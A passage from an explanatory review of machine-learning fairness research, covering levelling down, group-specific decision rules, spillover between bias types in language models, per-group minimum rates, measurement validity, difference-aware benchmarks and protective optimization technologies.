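| Ordinary training | 8% | 36% | 27% | 50% |
| Adversary | 7% | 32% | 28% | 53% |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 27% | 49% |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 30% | 61% |

On the smile task, the adversary lowered both rates but FairGrad increased them, so levelling down isn't inevitable. FairGrad also improved a common fairness measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the best and worst groups' performance, from 0.36 to 0.34.

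Maheshwari and colleagues say that most methods levelled down, but they count a method as levelling down if either group did worse than under ordinary training. They therefore include INLP on the smile task, where the worst-off group gained 2 points and the best-off group lost 1. Many of the differences are also no larger than the spread between runs.

With one protected attribute, the best method improved the worst-off group's result on CelebA by 26 points. With four, only the adversarial method improved it, by 3 points. Each extra attribute divides the data into smaller groups, which leaves fewer examples of each group to learn from.

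### The moral and legal objection

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains after the hospital has done this as far as it can, it could close the rest by flagging fewer white patients. More white patients would then miss out on care, and no Black patient would benefit.

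That last step makes sense only if equality is valuable in itself, regardless of its effect on people. Few philosophers hold this view, which is called strict egalitarianism. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, and sufficientarians want everyone to reach an acceptable minimum, so neither group has a reason to harm the white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that engineers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because gaps between groups are what they know how to measure.

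Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes right. A college that spends heavily on men's football may be unable to spend as much on women's sports, so fairness may require cutting the football budget. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, as a temporary protest on behalf of those couples. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such justifications rarely apply to machine learning, where researchers seldom justify levelling down at all.

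The legal objection to levelling down is weaker, at least in the United States. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi to close all its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such remedies treat people identically but still stigmatise the group that asked for access. For American law, this is mainly an argument about what equality law should achieve. They say EU law is harder to reconcile with levelling down because it aims at real equality of opportunity.

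One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's, but scans and job interviews can run out. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates avoidable levelling down from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. In the opening example, raising group 2's true positive rate from 60% to 76% means finding 24 more qualified people. If two in five of the extra people accepted are qualified, the company needs 60 more interviews for group 2, which must come from group 1 if the total can't increase.

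### Gains and losses in tabular data

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the worse-off group usually gains when the data is tabular. The researchers call the group that receives more favourable outcomes "privileged" and the other "unprivileged". They tested eight methods, including an adversary and reweighting, on 44 tasks drawn from five datasets, including Adult, and four kinds of model, and ran each method 20 times per task.

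The table covers the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute. It shows how often a method had a statistically significant and large effect, from the method with the fewest such effects to the one with the most. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a favourable prediction.

| Large change | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Unprivileged group's selection rate rose | 37.5% to 84.4% |
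| Unprivileged group's true positive rate rose | 21.9% to 87.5% |
| Privileged group's selection rate fell | 31.3% to 62.5% |
| Privileged group's true positive rate fell | 25.0% to 62.5% |

"Large" here means that results from runs with and without the method overlapped little, so a small but consistent change can count as large. The privileged group's true positive rate fell by an average of 1.4 to 5.8 points, depending on the method. Some drops were much larger, such as the one from 53.9% to 18.2% on one task with a method that adds synthetic people to the training data.

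One group's gains usually came with the other's losses, but the two didn't cancel out, so Chen and colleagues' term "zero-sum" is too strong. On average, that method raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by 8.1 points and lowered the privileged group's by 3.5. With another method, the gain was 2.5 points and the loss was 4.3. A one-point change also affects different numbers of people when the groups differ in size.

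In the 12 tasks with two protected attributes, the most privileged of the four groups had a lower selection rate in 49% of cases, and the least privileged had a higher one in 68%.

The contrast with images fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation. The tabular models still got about 9% of their training data wrong on average, so the methods could redistribute those errors, and the changes carried over to people outside the training data.

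The unprivileged group's false positive rate also rose significantly in 61% of cases. Chen and colleagues treat this as a benefit, since a false positive is a favourable outcome for someone who didn't qualify. That may be true of a job interview, but a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

### Changing decisions for one group only

Chen and colleagues then tried to keep the gains without the losses by modifying MirrorFair. MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a copy with altered protected attributes, then combines their predictions. Their variant, MirrorFairU, uses the combined predictions for the unprivileged group and the original model's predictions for everyone else.

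Compared with MirrorFair, the variant gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and a lower one in 1. The unprivileged group's results were almost always the same. Accuracy was about equal in 28 tasks, better in 2 and worse in 2. But the demographic parity gap was wider in 16 tasks and narrower in only 1, because the privileged group no longer lost anything.

The variant keeps the privileged group's original results by design, but its drawback is a larger rise in the overall selection rate, which went up by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.3 for MirrorFair. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, the difference is about 100 extra loans. A programme with a fixed number of places can't select more people.

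The legal problem is more serious, because the system must know each person's group when it makes the decision, and it applies a different rule to each group. Two people with the same qualifications could get different answers because one is a man and the other is a woman. Laws against direct discrimination (called disparate treatment in the US) forbid treating someone less favourably on such grounds. As the monitor of Upstart's lending model explained, US law generally bars lenders from using a protected attribute in a credit model. Chen and colleagues don't address this, so anyone who wants to use their proposal for loans or hiring needs legal advice first.

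### Biases that nobody targeted

Reducing one bias can change others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) cites earlier work on classifiers in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for another in an average of 57.5% of scenarios, and in as many as 88.3%.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether targeting one kind of bias affects others in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each intervention targeted gender, race, religion or profession bias with one of four techniques. Two techniques deleted a bias direction from the model's activations, one edited the model's weights, and one added an instruction to avoid stereotypes. After each intervention, they measured all four kinds of bias with StereoSet.

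StereoSet is a set of English sentences, each with three possible continuations. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, the stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English, and the irrelevant one is about dogs' tails. The benchmark produces two scores:

- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of examples in which the model gives at least one of the relevant continuations a higher probability than the irrelevant one. The ideal is 100.
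- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the one that contradicts it. The ideal is 50.

The combined score is the Idealized CAT score (ICAT):

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an intervention lowers the SS to 55 but also lowers the LMS to 78, the ICAT falls to 70.2 because the loss of coherence outweighs the reduction in stereotyping.

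When Chand and colleagues targeted profession bias, the ICAT score for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points. When they targeted race bias, the score fell by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. Across all experiments, the targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and the untargeted scores got significantly worse in 31.5%.

The profession score fell by almost the same amount whichever of the two attributes the techniques targeted. This suggests that they damaged the models generally, more than they traded one bias for another. Two of the techniques used plain deletion, the kind of activation edit that had broken some models in hiring tests. The averages for profession are also only just statistically significant, in a study that compared 16 combinations of target and measurement.

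A StereoSet score can show whether an intervention changed which of two prepared sentences a model rates as more likely, but not how the model would treat a job applicant. A model with an SS of 50 may still have stereotypes, since it could give the stereotype a much higher probability in half the examples and the opposite a much higher probability in the other half. Critics have also found badly written examples and doubtful stereotypes in the dataset. The religion part has only 78 examples, so an SS near 50 has a standard error of almost 6 points.

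Paraschou and colleagues trained three language models to prefer the correct answers to the gender questions in the BBQ benchmark, then tested them on questions about nine attributes. Across all questions, accuracy improved for most attributes. But on the half of the questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. It also fell for sexual orientation and disability. Lower accuracy on these questions means the models guessed more often, though not necessarily in line with a stereotype.

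Reducing one bias can also reduce others. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), reducing gender and race bias in three small models also improved scores for several other categories, including religion and nationality. The test was CrowS-Pairs, another set of stereotyped sentences with an ideal score of 50. BERT's overall score improved from 60.5 to 51.9, while TinyBERT's overshot the ideal, falling from 58.2 to 46.2. Since it is hard to predict whether a side effect will be good or bad, engineers need to measure the other attributes every time.

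### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the gap with a minimum for every group:

M(group) ≥ t, for every group

M is a rate such as the selection rate or the true positive rate, and t is the lowest acceptable value. Making the better-off group worse off doesn't help to meet this condition unless places are limited.

In a test on the Adult dataset with a separate cutoff for each group, the selection rate for men fell steadily as enforcing demographic parity closed the gap. Raising the minimum selection rate instead increased the rate for women until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. Closing the gap this way usually reduced accuracy more, because it meant accepting people based on less certain predictions. These results are for the data used to choose the cutoffs, so results for new people may be worse.

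*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a free toolkit that chooses the cutoffs on data the model hasn't trained on. In one test on Adult, a decision tree trained with Fairlearn had no gap in true positive rate on its training data but a gap of 8.8 points on new data. OxonFair reduced the gap on new data to 1.1 points at the same 81% accuracy. This is good evidence for using separate data, but the test limited a gap rather than setting a minimum. If people's groups are unknown, the toolkit can predict them with a second classifier. It still applies different cutoffs to different groups, so it has much the same legal problem as MirrorFairU.

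*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up is a family of criteria and doesn't specify which rate matters. Someone also has to choose that rate and set its minimum. Accepting everyone would meet any minimum true positive rate, so a limit on false positives is needed as well. Zietlow and colleagues prefer to judge a model by its accuracy for the worst-off group, but accuracy can also mislead, as it does for women in the Adult dataset.

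Another of their experiments gives the clearest evidence that targeting the worst-off group helps. They divided the CelebA photographs into four groups by gender and true label, repeatedly found the group with the lowest accuracy on a separate set of images, and added synthetic photographs of that group to the training data. With 160,000 original training images, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rate between women and men fell from 22.0 to 12.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. For use outside benchmarks, they recommend collecting more real data on the group with the worst performance.

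### Reporting every group's results

Measuring results separately by gender and by race can hide large differences between combinations of the two. Suppose four groups have equal numbers of qualified people, and a model correctly identifies 50% of the qualified Black women, 90% of the qualified Black men, 90% of the qualified white women and 50% of the qualified white men. The true positive rate is 70% for women, men, Black people and white people, so the gender and race gaps are both zero, even though the rates for the four groups differ by up to 40 percentage points.

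A minimum true positive rate for each combination of race and gender also applies to the larger groups. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for Black and white women, so if both are at least 70%, the rate for all women is too. However, rates for small groups are imprecise. With only 20 qualified people in a group, a true positive rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, so a report should give the number of qualified people next to each rate.

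Maheshwari and colleagues tried to capture both the worst-off group's performance and the comparison between groups in a single score. In their example, one model has true positive rates of 50% and 60% for two groups, and another has 65% and 95%. The first model is better if judged only by the gap between groups (10 points rather than 30), but both groups do better with the second.

However, their formula rewards inequality between groups. A lower score is supposed to be fairer, but the part that compares the groups, (1 − best rate) / (1 − worst rate), is 1 when they do equally well and gets smaller as the better-off group pulls ahead. Subtracting this fraction from 1 would fix the problem, but the scores they report match the uncorrected formula. Delaney and colleagues recommend looking at each group's results directly. Comparing those results with the rates from before mitigation shows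 which groups gained and which lost.

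## Whether fairness can be a single number

Even a table of results for every group contains only what somebody decided to measure. Critics argue that subjective choices shape the data behind the numbers, that a score may miss the harm people care about, that some situations call for treating groups differently, and that a system can hurt people in ways no test of the model would reveal.

### Subjective choices in data and models

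Waseem and colleagues base their criticism on the work of Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science and technology. Haraway argued in 1988 that people always produce knowledge from a particular position, shaped by their bodies and their place in society. People who claim to be objective deny that they have such a position, and can then dismiss other people's experience as subjective. Haraway called this the "God trick".

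Waseem and colleagues find the same pretence of neutrality throughout machine learning. Designers choose the task and the method, annotators choose the labels, sometimes without knowing how they will be used, and the model learns only the viewpoints in its data. In their example, translation systems turn the English words "doctor" and "nurse" into the German for a male doctor and a female nurse. Each translation is right in some contexts, but most training and evaluation methods assume a single correct answer. Even part-of-speech labels depend on a linguistic theory that suits some varieties of English better than others.

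Since such choices enter at every step, Waseem and colleagues conclude that mitigating bias is "near-impossible" and that researchers should stop equating fairness with eliminating bias. They want designers to ask whose experience the data and the model represent, and whose they leave out. Collecting more data is unlikely to help unless someone asks those questions.

An experiment on offensive language shows how much the choices matter. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes how annotators who were told about the dialect of the tweets they were labelling were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive. Suppose annotators without this information label 200 of 1,000 such tweets as offensive, and a classifier flags exactly those 200. Its false positive rate is zero. If annotators who know the dialect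 label only 120 of the 200 as offensive, the same classifier has wrongly flagged 80 of 880 harmless tweets, a rate of 9%.

So the size of a gap can depend on whose judgement produced the labels, but engineers may still be able to reduce it. In this example, they could adopt the second set of labels, retrain the classifier and measure whether it flags fewer harmless tweets. The argument rules out mitigation only if mitigation means removing all subjectivity, and most methods have a narrower aim. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, tried to keep a specific gap below a stated limit.

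Cutting a true positive rate gap from 16 points to 8 doesn't mean that half of the model's bias is gone, because there is no known total to halve, and another gap may have widened. Waseem and colleagues are right about this. They also accept that debiasing methods correct "a fraction of biases". If bias isn't a finite amount, this can only mean some biases out of many, and correcting some is a reasonable goal.

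They also warn that calling a model "bias-free" can hurt marginalised groups, because it hides whose viewpoint the model reflects. They argue this from theory and don't measure how often it happens. But the warning is easy to follow, since an engineer can report a smaller gap without claiming the model is neutral.

### Whether the score captures the harm

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, approach the problem with the methods of social science. Many of the things models deal with, such as a person's socioeconomic status or risk of reoffending, are constructs, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to make assumptions to infer them from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair systems come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement.

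One of their examples is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured a claimant's income over a one-month period starting when the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would get too little support. Another is COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants, which defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour, this measure overstates the difference between them, as the biased assessors' records did for the job applicants.

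Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people use it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists several of the components that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish. Four of them are easy to apply to bias scores:

- Content validity requires a score to cover everything relevant. The demographic parity gap covers how many people a company accepts from each group, but not whether it chose them with equal care.
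- Convergent validity requires it to agree with other measures of the same thing. When Lum and colleagues measured gender bias in bedtime stories and in language exercises, the results hardly agreed.
- Discriminant validity requires it not to pick up something else. A model's accuracy on the BBQ benchmark can rise just because the model has become more cautious.
- Predictive validity requires it to predict relevant facts. WEAT scores often failed to predict which systems performed worse for one group.

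Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers often measured something other than what worried them. They examined 146 papers on bias in language technology that appeared before May 2020 and compared each paper's stated motivation with what it measured or tried to reduce. The table leaves out 20 surveys, and a paper can count in more than one row.

| Subject | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
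|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other harms in how systems represent or serve groups | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with features of language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

At least 26 of the 30 papers that raised unfair allocation neither measured nor reduced it. Papers on word embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by its imagined effects on tasks such as screening résumés. The term "racial bias" also covered very different problems. Some papers used it when a system linked African-American names with unpleasant words, which concerns the people a text mentions. Others used it when a system rated African-American English as more offensive, which concerns the people who wrote the text.

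Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also want researchers to learn from the people a system affects, and to treat stereotyping as harmful in itself, whether or not it later affects hiring.

All this is a good argument for measuring fairness more carefully. Jacobs and Wallach themselves want researchers to build measurement models, state their assumptions and test them. Some gaps can be measured with few assumptions. If a company interviews everyone its model accepts, the gap in acceptance rates between groups is also the gap in interview rates. More researchers now measure decisions directly, as Karvonen and Marks did with résumés, although *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still describes construct validity as a neglected subject in AI evaluation.

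A model can also give two groups the same average score while applying different rules to them. Suppose a hiring model adds two points to women's scores for a certificate and subtracts two for a career break, but ignores both for men. If equal numbers of women have each, the average scores of women and men can match. Ferrara presents a test for such cases that calculates how much each input contributed to each prediction, then trains a classifier to guess the protected attribute from those contributions. If the guesses are better than chance, the model treats the groups differently.

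This test is very strict. If more men than women have ten years of experience, and the model rewards experience in everyone, the contributions will still help reveal a person's gender. A second test in Ferrara's thesis allows for this by checking whether a ranking depends on the protected attribute among people with the same task-relevant features, but somebody has to decide which features are relevant.

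People can't make that kind of decision by testing validity. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested" because people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Someone who prefers demographic parity to equal true positive rates may regard the difference in qualifications as an injustice that the employer should help to correct. Someone who disagrees has different values, and better statistics won't resolve that difference. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such differences openly, because debating them only in mathematics excludes the people the systems affect most.

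### When groups call for different answers

Engineers usually count any difference in how a model treats two groups as bias, and try to close the gap. But some questions have different correct answers for different groups. A shop that bans headgear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike.

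They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts about religion, occupations, US law and asylum. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values, and cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In every benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them the same. The answer options for each question are one group, the other group, or neither in particular.

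Let A be the number of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Let M be the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + M)

A model with A = 600 and M = 200 scores 0.60 and 0.75. Random answers score about 0.33 on both measures. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness, though it would do very well on most older benchmarks.

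Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to avoid bias, it answered that neither gender was.

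Newer models have the same problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four normative benchmarks. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They therefore tried a two-stage prompt that tells the model to decide whether group membership matters before it answers. The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the affirmative action questions, such as whether to make an effort to recruit more Black or White Americans as university teachers. The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy they report.

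| Prompt | Correct when a distinction is the right answer | Correct when equal treatment is the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 77% | 44% |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 5% | 100% |
| Two stages | 90% | 14% |

Neither prompt helped the model tell when to make a distinction. The first made it treat groups alike almost every time, and the second made it single out a group far too often. In the first stage of the two-stage prompt, the model classified group membership as relevant to 97% of the questions, when the right figure was 50%. Across all ten models, the two-stage prompt raised accuracy on questions calling for a distinction from 57% to 85%, but overall accuracy stayed at 55%. Zhang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the models already had the ability. The unchanged overall accuracy suggests that, on this benchmark at least, the prompt mainly changed how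 often the models picked a group.

Training may work better than prompting. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave models the related task of judging whether a question calls for a distinction, without answering it. Llama-3 8B judged that 89% of the questions did, although only half did, so this small model erred in the opposite direction. After training on explanations from a stronger model and then a round of corrections, its accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. On equal-treatment questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 73%, while accuracy on the others barely fell.

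The corrections were necessary because the first round of training made some explanations more harmful. In one example, the trained model was asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. It correctly answered yes, but justified this by claiming that Catholics understand morality better than others. An accuracy score would not reveal such cases, because it measures only whether the answer is right. The corrections removed 73% of them.

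Erasing a protected attribute from a model could cause the same trouble as the instructions to be unbiased, because the model may need that attribute to answer some questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that the ability to make distinctions is easy to damage. In seven open models, they switched off the 100 neurons in each layer most strongly associated with this ability. Accuracy on questions calling for a distinction fell by 14 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for random neurons. Engineers should therefore check whether any use of a general-purpose model depends on an attribute before erasing it.

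The normative benchmarks also have a weakness, because someone who opposes affirmative action would mark many of the "correct" answers wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using only the benchmarks whose values fit the user's purpose. They generally advise against averaging the scores. For ambiguous cases, they suggest letting the user choose. Google Translate does this when a Turkish sentence about a doctor doesn't specify gender, offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

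### Harm outside the model

A model can satisfy every fairness measure and still be part of a harmful system. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a policing model that distributes officers fairly between neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, the same number of patrols still harms them more. A housing platform may accept guests of every race equally often while driving up rents for people who never use it. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) adds the case of a ride-hailing company that holds wages down. Equalising pay between groups of drivers doesn't solve the main problem, which is low pay.

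Fairness methods also rely on the company that runs a system to fix it, but the company may lack the information or the motive to do so. Kulynych and colleagues therefore propose protective optimization technologies (POTs), which let the people affected change the system's behaviour from outside.

They worked through the case of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near a bridge to New York City. When the highway was busy, the navigation app Waze sent drivers through the town. Even if the app treated all its users equally, Leonia's residents would still have the traffic. The town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, but this turned out to be illegal.

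Kulynych and colleagues looked for the least disruptive way to slow down the town's roads, for example with speed bumps or lower speed limits, so that Waze would no longer recommend them. They represented the town as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments and solved this problem:

minimise Σ c·μ, subject to: every route through town takes at least t* minutes

The sum runs over all road segments. For each segment, μ is 1 if the town slows it down and 0 if not, and c is the cost of slowing it, for which they used the segment's length. The variable t* is the time the same trip takes on the highway.

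In a simulation that assumed Waze always chooses the fastest route, the route through town, without any changes, became the faster one when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make each segment take up to 25% longer, it could keep the traffic out until the highway slowed to 26 miles per hour, or 19 miles per hour with increases of up to 75%. But residents' own journeys would take longer too, the traffic would probably move to another town, and nothing would help if the highway came to a standstill.

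Kulynych and colleagues' second case is credit scoring. They simulated a bank that trains its model on 800 German loans, and looked for new loans that volunteers could take out and repay to influence the next version of the model. With ten such loans, the bank wrongly refused nine fewer people with little money, but it also lent to more people who couldn't repay. The researchers add that loans on bad terms can leave poor borrowers worse off in the long run, so even a smaller gap in refusals may not be a benefit.

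Ferrara makes a similar point about systems that connect people. A social network that suggests new contacts can make popular users more central and minorities more isolated, because each suggestion affects the next. A navigation app that always recommends the shortest route sends all potential customers past the same few shops. Ferrara proposes varying the recommendations among routes that are nearly as short, so that shops with the fewest passing customers get more.

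These remedies weaken the case against numbers. Kulynych and colleagues criticise optimisation, but they also use it, with the town rather than the company choosing the objective. Engineers can measure traffic, rents and wages as well as gaps between groups. Numbers don't help much in deciding whether a system should exist at all. A facial surveillance system may work equally well for every skin colour and still invade everyone's privacy. But these wider harms are no reason to ignore a gap inside a model. A hospital that decides to use an X-ray model still needs to know whether it misses more disease in women.

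### Which biases to reduce

In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) offer a way to decide which differences between groups need fixing. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define a bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A coin is biased if it lands on heads more often than on tails, and a model is biased if it treats two groups differently where some standard requires it to treat them alike. On this definition a bias isn't necessarily bad, because the world is full of asymmetries and a model without any would describe it wrongly.

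Waters and Honenberger hold that a bias can be unacceptable for three reasons. It may make the system less accurate about what it represents, it may lead to an unfair distribution of resources or attention, or it may break a valid rule of reasoning, such as a law of probability.

They apply this to word embeddings. If "male" is closer to "prostate" than "female" is, they recommend leaving the embeddings alone. If "male" is closer to "doctor" than "female" is, they recommend finding the cause and correcting it, for instance by retraining on different data. They also consider records in which Black Americans reoffend more often than White Americans. An engineer should first check whether the sample or the measurements are skewed. If neither is skewed, the difference may be accurate, but it may still reflect unfair conditions, and decisions based on it shouldn't perpetuate those conditions.

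The definition leaves open the difficult question of what is unfair. Both associations in the embeddings are asymmetries, and both may accurately reflect the text the model learned from. Only a judgement about fairness distinguishes them. Waters and Honenberger acknowledge that their reasons are a guide to the evidence and arguments people need but can't settle every case on their own.

They also seem too quick to accept a higher false positive rate for men than for women in a model that predicts prostate cancer. Women are the wrong comparison here, but a false positive can still lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The rate might differ between Black and White men, so it should still be compared across other groups.

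Defining a bias as a departure from a standard helps to resolve the dispute about whether bias is a finite quantity. Each standard defines its own bias, which people can often measure and sometimes reduce to zero. But there are many possible standards, and some of them conflict when base rates differ, so it makes little sense to add up the biases and call the total the amount of bias in a model.

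### What a stated number is good for

A vendor that reports a fairness number for a hiring tool commits to a definition, a dataset and a result, and critics can dispute all three. If the vendor only calls the tool fair, critics have nothing to check. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell published full counts for the Adult dataset, so readers could check who had gained and who had lost. In the Upstart dispute, both sides could at least use numbers to say exactly what they disagreed about.

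This benefit depends on explaining the number. Most job applicants would get little from "The true positive rate gap is 2 points", but they can question "Qualified women and qualified men have almost the same chance of an interview, according to our past assessors", for example by asking who the assessors were. Stating the smallest gap that the test could have detected in a group of that size also helps, and Ferrara shows how to work it out.

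A report can list several scores side by side, so that no single number has to cover everything. Somebody still has to choose between models, and combining the scores into a weighted total or an average can hide what matters most. On the affirmative action questions, GPT-5.6 Luna had an overall accuracy of about 52% whether it was given the instruction to be unbiased or the two-stage prompt, although it failed in opposite ways in the two cases. Setting a separate minimum for each score would have exposed both failures.
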